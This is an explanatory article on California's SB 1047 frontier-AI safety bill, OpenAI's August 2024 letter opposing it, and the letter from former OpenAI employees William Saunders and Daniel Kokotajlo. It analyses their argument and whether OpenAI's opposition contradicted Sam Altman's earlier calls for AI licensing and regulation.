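# The 2024 letter by former OpenAI employees on the company's opposition to California's SB 1047

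## The bill, the company and the letters of August 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have put safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

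OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, came out against the bill a week before the final votes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the company's reasons in a letter to Wiener dated August 21, 2024. A day later, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI that year, urged the state to enact SB 1047 in a letter to Newsom and the leaders of the two houses, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They accused OpenAI of fighting the kind of regulation that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly asked for. How far the accusation holds depends first on what the bill would have required OpenAI to do.

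### What SB 1047 required

The enrolled (final) version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both houses approved, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, these were models whose training both used more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. Models near this scale, the most capable of their time, are usually called frontier models. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that it trained the model further, took on duties of its own only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

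The bill defined a "developer" by what a company trained, regardless of where it had its headquarters. When opponents predicted that firms would leave the state, Wiener replied that the rules would still bind any business offering its services to Californians, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The bill's duties all concerned "critical harm", of which it listed three kinds: mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it. A final clause covered other harms of comparable severity. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

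For a covered model, the main provisions were as follows:

- Protocol: before training, the developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm, and publish a redacted copy.
- Testing: before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests.
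- Shutdown: the developer had to be able to halt training promptly, along with every copy of the model under its control.
- Audits: from January 1, 2026, the developer had to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted report.
- Incident reports: the developer had 72 hours to tell the state Attorney General about a safety incident.
- Whistleblowers: the developer could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so.
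- Enforcement: the Attorney General could sue developers that broke these rules.

The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The general standard was "reasonable care", which American courts already apply in negligence cases. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Each company would have written its own plan rather than follow tests prescribed by the state, and a court might later have had to decide whether the plan was good enough. Wiener called this a light touch and critics found it vague; the design gives some support to both descriptions.

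The largest fines were for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For these, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum fine was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders.

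The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations. It would also have started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

### The August amendments

This bill was milder than the one the Senate had approved on May 21. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that vote as 32 to 1. Wiener made the biggest changes on August 15, as the bill cleared a key committee of the Assembly, the Legislature's lower house. Part of the pressure for them came from Anthropic, a rival AI developer in San Francisco. *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), in the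 Los Angeles Times, reported that Anthropic had written to an Assembly member on July 23 with proposals that included having the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of policing their practices beforehand.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. Developers would no longer certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They would have to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Specific tests had to be on record before a model's release rather than before its training. The $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent,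 so no agency could later extend the duties to small developers who adapt other companies' models.

One change strengthened the bill's public disclosure requirements. The earlier draft would have required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the Frontier Model Division. Once the bill no longer included that body, Wiener instead required developers to publish redacted versions and entitled the Attorney General to see the originals.

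The amendment that drew the most comment concerned when the state could enforce the bill. Writers at Brookings, a Washington research institute, called it the most significant amendment and said it let the Attorney General sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. *California Blinks*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gave a similar account. The enrolled text allowed slightly more than that. It required actual harm or an imminent threat for the fines based on training costs, but ordinary injury or property damage was enough to meet that condition. A separate clause allowed court orders without the condition, although Calvin noted that existing California law already reserves them for conduct that threatens irreparable injury. In practice, the Attorney General could have done little about a careless company that had not yet hurt anyone.

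Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that the bill had been "watered down". Marcus had the stronger case on enforcement, because the state lost most of its power to punish bad practice before an accident. Wald had a point about open source, because the company that first released a model still had to take reasonable care over what others might turn it into, even though the amendments protected people who adapted it cheaply.

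In OpenAI's letter, Kwon was most probably opposing the version of August 19, which already contained Wiener's concessions. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended texts dated August 19 and August 22, and his letter falls between the two. He objected to the bill "as currently written" and named the Attorney General's office and the Board of Frontier Models as the bodies that would enforce it, but did not mention the Frontier Model Division. Although his reference to the Board is weak evidence, since earlier drafts had a smaller version of it, a critic of state oversight would very likely have mentioned a whole new regulator if it had still been in the text. The enrolled text kept both the Board and the Attorney General's role, so the last round of changes did not remove what he had objected to.

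### OpenAI's opposition letter

Kwon wrote that OpenAI shared the bill's goal of safe development and supported the intent of some provisions, but that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. He argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise thinner. He also argued that a single federal framework would do more for innovation, and for the country's lead over China, than a patchwork of state laws. Kwon warned that SB 1047 would slow the growth of California's AI industry and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave, and he quoted a similar warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose. As evidence that the federal government was already acting, he cited President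 Biden's executive order on AI, the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from leading developers, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. He thought states could legislate on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and offered OpenAI's help with those laws.

### Saunders and Kokotajlo

William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, working on the Alignment team, later the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems once they became more capable than the people supervising them. He resigned on February 15, 2024, according to Marcus, who interviewed him for *Scoop*, an article that appeared as the former employees' letter came out. Saunders told Marcus that he had lost faith that the company would honor its safety commitments. A month later, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), prepared for a Senate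 subcommittee, he similarly said he no longer believed that OpenAI would on its own make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the company's term for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left in 2024, had been on OpenAI's policy staff, whereas Saunders had worked in safety research. In their letter to Newsom, they wrote that they had joined OpenAI to help make very powerful systems safe, and resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" them.

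Both had already signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of leading AI companies, which Saunders reprinted with his testimony. The signatories wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the dangers and limits of their own systems, but had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. They said employees could disclose it, but confidentiality agreements limited what they could say. Ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, they argued, because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

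The signatories ended the open letter by asking the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked the companies to support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They did not mention SB 1047, but on June 18 the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee quoted the letter's opening lines at the start of their analysis of the bill.

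The open letter *A Right to Warn* had asked companies to make promises. In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo asked the state to impose duties on companies and give employees a legal right to take their concerns to the Attorney General. Saunders told Marcus that the bill could be improved but was still the best attempt he had seen to put a check on the power of AI companies.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", Digital Trends reported. The company also repeated Kwon's case for federal policy.

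### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16. Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave the first counts as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, which differ slightly from the final tallies. The bill reached Newsom on September 9. For the rest of the month, companies, researchers, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office for or against signing it.

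Newsom (2024) explained his decision in a message to the Senate. His main objection was that the bill selected models by cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted any such law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

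Wiener responded scornfully in the statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office had offered none of this advice while there was time to use it. The two complaints are compatible if Newsom meant that size is a poor measure of danger, so that a law based on it covers some harmless uses and misses some dangerous models. The bill's text supports his point about small models. The Government Operations Agency could have adjusted the computing threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so a model trained from scratch for less than that would have remained outside the law however dangerous it was. His point about basic functions is weaker, because the bill's duties concerned only critical harm. A developer would have had to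 assess a model before release, then review its safeguards and hire an auditor every year, but the bill did not require a separate assessment of each ordinary task that customers gave the model.

In his veto message, Newsom did not adopt the central argument of OpenAI's opposition letter. He wrote that he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. But he pointed to federal work, particularly the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing, as the kind of evidence a state law should build on. He named no company in the message and did not connect the veto to OpenAI's letter. The Legislature had until November 30 to override the veto and did not.

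After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to draft a policy framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Senator Scott Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which his office promoted as a way to write developers' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

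## What the former employees' letter argues

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote to Governor Newsom, Senate President pro Tempore Mike McGuire and Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, the three people with the most say over the bill at that point. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* is two pages long and dated August 22, 2024. The two gave it to Politico first, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). The web version, Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024), has the same wording but is dated August 23.

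Kokotajlo had backed SB 1047 before OpenAI came out against it. In The Markup's August 12, 2024 article *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he welcomed its whistleblower protections and moves toward transparency. He called the bill a step in the right direction, but not enough to prevent AI's potential harms.

### The argument in steps

Saunders and Kokotajlo did not number their points, and they mixed their case for the bill with their case against OpenAI. Put in order, their reasoning is roughly this:

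1. Developing frontier AI models without adequate precautions creates foreseeable risks of catastrophe.
2. The public therefore needs accurate information about these models, and developers need duties that someone can enforce.
3. OpenAI's record gives the public no reason to trust the company without such duties.
4. OpenAI has called for regulation.
5. SB 1047 asks for little beyond what OpenAI has already promised to do.
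6. The federal measures that OpenAI prefers are no substitute for the bill.
7. So OpenAI's opposition contradicts its public position, does not seem to be in good faith, and casts doubt on its promises.

The former employees supported premise 1, the risk of catastrophe, by citing a paper in *Science* by 25 leading scientists and Altman's remark that the worst case for AI could be "lights out for all of us". Their examples were cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons. They conceded that "truly dangerous systems" did not exist yet, so their warning concerned the models that companies were trying to build. Many opponents of the bill rejected this premise. Goldman (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Exodus at OpenAI* that the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought fears of AI's threat to humanity were overhyped. OpenAI could not easily have said the same,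 given Altman's remark and Kwon's praise for the bill's focus on safety.

Premise 2 is mainly about who controls the information. If disclosure is voluntary, the company decides what outsiders learn. Its own employees would be the first to notice a serious danger. Saunders and Kokotajlo argued that parts of the bill addressed this problem, namely the requirement to publish a safety and security protocol, the protection for employees who report to the Attorney General, and the penalties for companies that mislead the public. They described those penalties as applying once there was harm or an imminent threat, so they were defending the version of the bill that Wiener had weakened in August. Saunders seems to have cared most about the whistleblower clause. After interviewing him, Marcus wrote that the clause was one of the most important reasons to pass the bill, because confidentiality agreements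 could still silence employees even after OpenAI had relaxed its ban on criticism.

On OpenAI's record (premise 3), they listed a premature release of GPT-4 in India, erratic behavior by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, security lapses, the departure of prominent safety researchers, and exit agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity. They did not mention that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India, a detail Kokotajlo gave in The Markup.

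For OpenAI's calls for regulation (premise 4), Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed to Altman's testimony to Congress and quoted him as saying that "obviously [OpenAI would] comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The quotation is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, it comes from a private email Altman sent to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman was proposing an AI project at Y Combinator, a startup incubator, and wrote "we'd comply", which they changed to "[OpenAI would] comply". The project had some features of the later OpenAI, including a nonprofit to hold the technology, but Altman was pitching it privately, not stating a public position on regulation. Premise 4 therefore depends on the testimony, which Altman gave in public as head of the company.

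The promises in premise 5 are the voluntary commitments that OpenAI made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Saunders and Kokotajlo said that developers had "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements through such commitments. The main difference, they argued, was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their word, and would hold them accountable if they were not. The Decoder reported that Wiener made much the same argument in his reply to OpenAI, saying that the bill would have the large labs do the testing they had already committed to.

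The former employees objected to the federal alternatives (premise 6), arguing that neither existing federal efforts nor the bills in Congress protected whistleblowers or could stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They did not expect Congress to act, but added that if it did, it could preempt (override) California's law.

### What the conclusion depends on

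The first three premises are reasons to pass the bill regardless of what OpenAI has said about regulation. They do little to establish the conclusion about OpenAI, because a company can contradict itself whether the bill is good or bad. That conclusion rests mostly on premises 4, 5 and 6, and it combines three charges that need different amounts of support.

The charge of inconsistency depends on all three premises. Altman's calls for regulation are not enough, since asking for regulation does not mean agreeing to every bill. Mowshowitz (2024), who supported the bill, conceded this in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*. To show a contradiction, Saunders and Kokotajlo had to argue that SB 1047 was close to what OpenAI already accepted, and that the company's stated reason for wanting a different law did not hold up. Mowshowitz thought the second point was more telling. The only concrete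 objection he could find in OpenAI's letter was that the bill came from a state, and he found no statement that the company would support the same rules in a federal law.

The premises don't show that OpenAI acted in bad faith, because Kwon could have been wrong about the federal measures and still have believed what he wrote. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that it was "perfectly clear" that the federal efforts were no substitute and that "OpenAI knows as much", but they gave no evidence of what anyone at the company knew. They also called the warnings of an exodus from California "contrived", because OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and then stayed. That gives some reason to discount the warnings, but OpenAI could have meant the earlier threat and then changed its mind. A poor safety record might also justify giving OpenAI less benefit of the doubt, which is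 the only way premise 3 bears on the conclusion. The two signatories seem to have known that this charge was less well supported, since they wrote only that the complaints "don't seem in good faith".

In a draft he showed Marcus, Saunders wrote that a company acting in good faith could have proposed amendments months earlier, including one to end the California law once a similar federal law existed. It is unclear whether OpenAI asked for any changes in private. In OpenAI's opposition letter, Kwon thanked Wiener for his staff's "engagement with us over the last several months", but did not say what the two sides had discussed.

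The doubt about OpenAI's promises depends mainly on premise 5. If a company says it will do something voluntarily and then resists a legal duty to do it, it may want to stay free to stop. This argument works whether or not Altman ever asked for regulation. It does not prove that OpenAI meant to break its word, because a company might intend to keep a promise and still object to the body that would enforce it, as Kwon did when he objected to enforcement by state agencies. But the former employees claimed only that the opposition was "raising questions about the strength of those commitments", and their evidence supports that claim if the bill and the promises overlap as much as they said.

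Kokotajlo put the point more strongly a few days later, telling Goldman that OpenAI's opposition was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He recalled that the plan was for people at OpenAI and across the industry to study the long-term risks and get companies to commit to responses if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, then use the results as a template for legislation. If that was the plan, SB 1047 was the next step, and resisting the bill meant leaving the plan unfinished. This is one former employee's recollection, however, and it is not in the letter.

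### The comparison with Anthropic

Saunders and Kokotajlo cited Anthropic as an example of constructive criticism of the bill. Anthropic had named specific problems, asked for changes, and concluded that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. The comparison helps their case because Anthropic was also a frontier developer that would have had to comply with the law and had an interest in keeping its requirements light. But Anthropic did not endorse SB 1047. It told Newsom that it was not certain the benefits outweighed the costs and that it still had concerns about parts of the bill.

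The two men also wrote that they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, without saying which. A week after the letter, Saunders explained his own objections in an essay, *Principles for the AGI race* (Saunders, 2024). He regretted the loss of the Frontier Model Division, the planned regulator that Wiener had dropped from the bill. Saunders thought it could have recruited people who understood the technology and could represent the public when companies made dangerous decisions. It would have advised the Attorney General but could not have imposed fines. If Anthropic feared that a misguided regulator would punish companies before any harm had occurred, he wrote, it could have asked for lower fines instead.

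Saunders also rejected Anthropic's argument that liability after the fact should satisfy people who doubt catastrophic risks, since they could ignore those risks at their own peril. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the danger or did not believe in it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone who is sure nothing will go wrong, and the peril would extend well beyond the company. He praised Anthropic for how it had taken part in the debate, but thought some of the changes it had requested made the bill worse.

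### What the letter leaves out

The letter added little new evidence, although the word "whistleblowers" in its title might suggest a disclosure. Saunders and Kokotajlo revealed no risk finding that OpenAI had suppressed and cited no internal document about its lobbying. They linked to a Bloomberg report about the company's opposition letter as their source for its decision to lobby against the bill. Their other links lead mostly to news articles, public statements, Altman's testimony and a court filing. Some of the material, such as the exit agreements, came from their own experience, but it was already public by August. They did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law or breaching its commitments to the White House. An outsider could have written most of the letter from the same sources, which makes it easy to check.

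Saunders and Kokotajlo also mostly did not answer Kwon's argument that states would weaken federal expertise by competing for the same specialists. They replied that the federal government was not doing enough, which may be true even if California would have done the job badly. Saunders came closest to an answer when he later defended the Frontier Model Division as a place where a state could build its own expertise, but by then the division was no longer in the bill.

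Despite their criticism, the former employees ended the letter by hoping that "with appropriate regulation" OpenAI might still live up to its mission of building AGI safely.

### OpenAI's reply and the press coverage

An OpenAI spokesperson complained to Business Insider of a "mischaracterization" without specifying what it was, and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter for the company's reasons for opposing the bill. The spokesperson most likely meant that the former employees had portrayed a preference for federal rules as opposition to regulation in general.

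On that reading, the reply bears on premises 4 and 6. Kwon had written that OpenAI supported federal regulation, and a company that wants federal rules can oppose a state bill without contradicting itself. OpenAI had some grounds for complaint, because Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman opposes regulation when "actual regulation is on the table" and did not mention the company's support for federal bills in that passage. However, they had dismissed those bills as inadequate earlier in their letter. The spokesperson's statement did not answer that objection, and Kwon's letter predated it.

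The reply did not address the other premises. OpenAI had little reason to dispute the risk of catastrophe, which Altman himself had acknowledged. Its silence on premise 5 matters more, because the doubt about its promises depends on the overlap between those promises and the bill. Kwon did not answer premise 5 in his letter either. He wrote that the White House commitments "reinforced our existing practices", but he did not name any duty in the bill that went beyond them.

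OpenAI addressed parts of premise 3 elsewhere. Before the letter appeared, its spokespeople told The Markup that company policy protected employees' right to raise concerns with any government agency, and that the company had removed the nondisparagement terms for departing staff. After the letter, a spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

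Several news reports got details of the exchange wrong. Goldman wrote that the former employees had sent their letter to Wiener, the bill's author. The Decoder said Kwon had written to Newsom, who only received a copy. Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* dated Kwon's letter to February, when Wiener introduced the bill. Krietzberg, in *OpenAI whistleblowers like SB 1047*, called both signatories engineers, but Kokotajlo had signed as a former member of the policy staff.

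Some outlets also made the accusation sound harsher. Digital Trends wrote of Altman's "hypocrisy", and Windows Central wrote in a headline that the former researchers claimed his public support for AI regulation was "a facade". Saunders and Kokotajlo used neither word, though they made a similar accusation in claiming that OpenAI knew its federal alternatives were inadequate.

Their letter is also easy to confuse with a later statement that supported the bill and had far more signatories. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta issued that statement in September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

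## What it means to support regulation

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo accused Sam Altman of calling for AI regulation and then opposing it when a real law was on offer. Whether that is a contradiction depends on what Altman and OpenAI had actually supported. "Support" can mean at least four things:

- Support in principle: the company thinks governments should regulate AI, but does not say how.
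- Support for a kind of institution: the company names the machinery it wants, such as a licensing agency or compulsory audits.
- Support for a particular bill: the company endorses a text that spells out duties and penalties.
- A promise to support any rule: the company says it will back whatever lawmakers decide.

A company that supports regulation in principle can still oppose a bill because of its defects, so opposing SB 1047 would by itself be a contradiction only if OpenAI had promised to support any rule. Endorsing one bill also does not imply support for another unless the two contain similar duties, and the federal bills that OpenAI cited in its opposition letter did not resemble SB 1047. As Jason Kwon described them, one gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another widened access to research resources, the third supported AI education, and none placed a duty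 on companies that train frontier models.

Support for a kind of institution is harder to judge. A company may ask for such an institution and then oppose a bill that does part of the same job. It is contradicting itself if its objections to the bill would apply equally to the institution, but not if they concern something specific to the bill.

### Altman's testimony in May 2023

Altman testified under oath before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law on May 16, 2023. He said government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about independent laboratories that would publish scorecards for AI models, Altman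 called it a great idea and said independent audits were very important. He also wanted some form of international oversight and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent.

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman called regulation of AI "essential" and said it was vital that the leading companies test their models before release, use outside testers as well as their own, and publish the results. A broad range of experts and organisations would keep the standards up to date. He wrote that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" to make sure that companies complied. Registration could be a weaker requirement than licensing, because a company that only has to register may not need anyone's permission to go ahead.

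Altman was firmer when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do. He said he would "form a new agency" to license the most capable systems, with the power to withdraw licences and enforce safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Arkansas Online's *ChatGPT chief calls for AI rules* reported that he wanted licences for large models, safety regulations, and tests that a model must pass before the public could use it.

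Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". But when Durbin asked who should be liable for harm, Altman said that companies like OpenAI bore a lot of responsibility, that users did too, and that he did not yet know the right answer.

Six days after the hearing, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, published a post on the company's website about governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power would probably need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wanted to let companies and open-source projects build models below a significant threshold without licences or audits.

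The former employees were therefore right that OpenAI had called for regulation. Altman had gone well beyond support in principle by describing an institution with the power to stop a company from building a model. But he had not endorsed a bill to create it, and he offered the senators most of his ideas as suggestions.

### The remark about "all regulation"

The only evidence that Altman ever promised to support any rule is the line about "all regulation" in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. It comes from a private email he sent to Elon Musk in May 2015. Saunders and Kokotajlo linked the line to the lawsuit Musk filed against Altman and OpenAI in San Francisco on February 29, 2024. According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), OpenAI, Inc. came into existence on December 8, 2015, more than six months after the email.

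*Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the full email, which is a few lines long. Altman wrote that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The pitch ends with the remark about regulation. Musk replied that it was "probably worth a conversation".

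The remark has little value as a promise because Altman made it in a private email to Musk, which lawmakers and the public had not seen and could not have relied on. Altman also had a reason to sound keen on regulation. He was proposing a project to Musk, a possible backer who, by his own account in the complaint, was urging AI regulation at the time and raised it with President Obama in a 2015 meeting.

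The email is still some evidence of what Altman thought, or what he wanted Musk to think he thought. A month later, in a message of June 24, 2015, printed in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, he proposed holding back a "regulation letter" until the new lab was under way, then releasing it with a note about the constraints the world needed for safety. He expected more people to support it once it was out. This fits the view that Altman took regulation seriously from the start. But the earlier email described a hypothetical project and did not commit OpenAI to a position nine years later. Saunders and Kokotajlo weakened their case by placing it beside his sworn testimony as though the two were comparable.

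### The licence Altman proposed and the bill OpenAI opposed

Without a promise to support any rule, the charge of contradiction depends on how the institution Altman described compares with SB 1047.

| Subject | Altman's proposals of May 2023 | SB 1047 | Which was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to build or release a model | Licence, or possibly registration | None needed | Altman's, if it meant a licence |
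| Safety standards | Common standards, with tests a model must pass | The developer's own protocol and a duty of reasonable care | Altman's |
| Outside checks | External testing before release and independent audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Altman's, before release |
| Publication | Test results | Redacted protocol and audit report | About equal |
| Penalties | Loss of the licence | Fines, damages and court orders | Depends on the case |
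| Incident reports, whistleblower protection and shutdown | Not in the written testimony | Required | SB 1047 |

Altman's proposal was clearly stricter than SB 1047 on control before release. Under the bill, a company could have released a model without permission, and the state could mostly have acted only once harm had occurred or was imminent. Altman's agency could have refused a licence at the outset. Losing a licence might also have cost a company far more than the bill's maximum fine for a first violation.

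SB 1047 included a legal channel for employees to report dangers to the government and a deadline for reporting accidents, neither of which Altman had asked for in his written testimony. It also let the Attorney General seek damages, whereas Altman had left liability open. A company could accept a licensing agency and still honestly dislike these provisions, but Kwon did not object to any of them specifically.

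The comparison between Altman's licensing proposal and SB 1047 is limited, because the proposal was a few sentences long and the bill was a finished text. His proposed agency would have been weaker than the bill if it had licensed every applicant. His testimony gave no figure for the capability threshold, so it is impossible to say which models would have needed a licence, and leaving such conditions unwritten makes licensing easier to support.

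Kwon's main objections were that California was the wrong government to act and that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. Neither is an argument against a federal licensing agency. OpenAI may also have preferred uniform rules before the bill existed. At the 2023 hearing Gary Marcus, another witness, warned that separate rules for places like Missouri and California would make life difficult for AI companies. Altman spoke next and said he wanted "to echo support for what Mr. Marcus said". This is only weak evidence of his view on state laws, since Marcus was mainly discussing international coordination and Altman went on to discuss that. Marcus later took the opposite side from OpenAI on SB 1047.

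Kwon also wrote that SB 1047 would "slow the pace of innovation", which is harder to reconcile with Altman's testimony. If a duty to write and follow a safety plan slows innovation, a duty to obtain a licence should slow it more, whichever government issues the licence. Kwon partly answered this by writing that federal policies would foster innovation better than a patchwork of state laws. But that is an objection to having many state laws, and he also blamed SB 1047 itself. He did not mention the licensing that Altman had proposed. Saunders and Kokotajlo's criticism of this part of OpenAI's case is fair, but it does not apply to the argument for federal rules.

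### The European AI Act

OpenAI had already faced a similar choice over the European Union's AI Act, which it tried to change. The Act was to apply in every member country, so an objection to local rules cannot explain those efforts.

Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the EU's draft AI Act. In a paper it sent them in September 2022, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk" by default, because the danger lay in particular uses. High-risk systems faced demanding requirements, including human oversight. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, although it gave their developers some separate duties. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

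Altman made the dispute over the EU's AI Act public in May 2023, about a week after he asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited this threat in their letter, but not OpenAI's lobbying over what the Act should require, which bears more directly on whether the company supported regulation.

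The two positions do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI wrote its European paper eight months before the Senate hearing and mainly about GPT-3, which it could have thought fell below the threshold for strict rules. Asking for changes to a draft is also different from asking a governor or parliament to reject it. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic for requesting amendments to SB 1047, and OpenAI's conduct in Europe was closer to Anthropic's in California than to its own there. Even so, OpenAI asked for lighter duties when a large jurisdiction was close to passing a binding law, which makes it harder to believe that it opposed SB 1047 only because it was a state bill.

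### Two hard cases

A company might ask Congress for a strict licensing agency, then oppose a state bill that would do little more than make it publish a safety plan. It might honestly think that a weak law would relieve the pressure on Congress to pass a strong one, or that it would have to rebuild its compliance work when the federal law arrived. But as long as Congress does nothing, neither law binds the company, and that should bother it if it really wants strict rules. It could ask for a clause ending the state law once a federal one exists, as Saunders thought OpenAI should have done, and it could draft a federal bill for a member of Congress to introduce.

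A company could praise regulation every year and still oppose every bill that would bind it. Each refusal might be sound, because most bills have faults. But a legislator would learn nothing from the praise, since a company that opposed all regulation would lobby against the same bills. The first company's reasons for opposing each bill would then matter more than its general statements. Lawmakers can write a bill to meet an objection only if the objection stays the same from one bill to the next.

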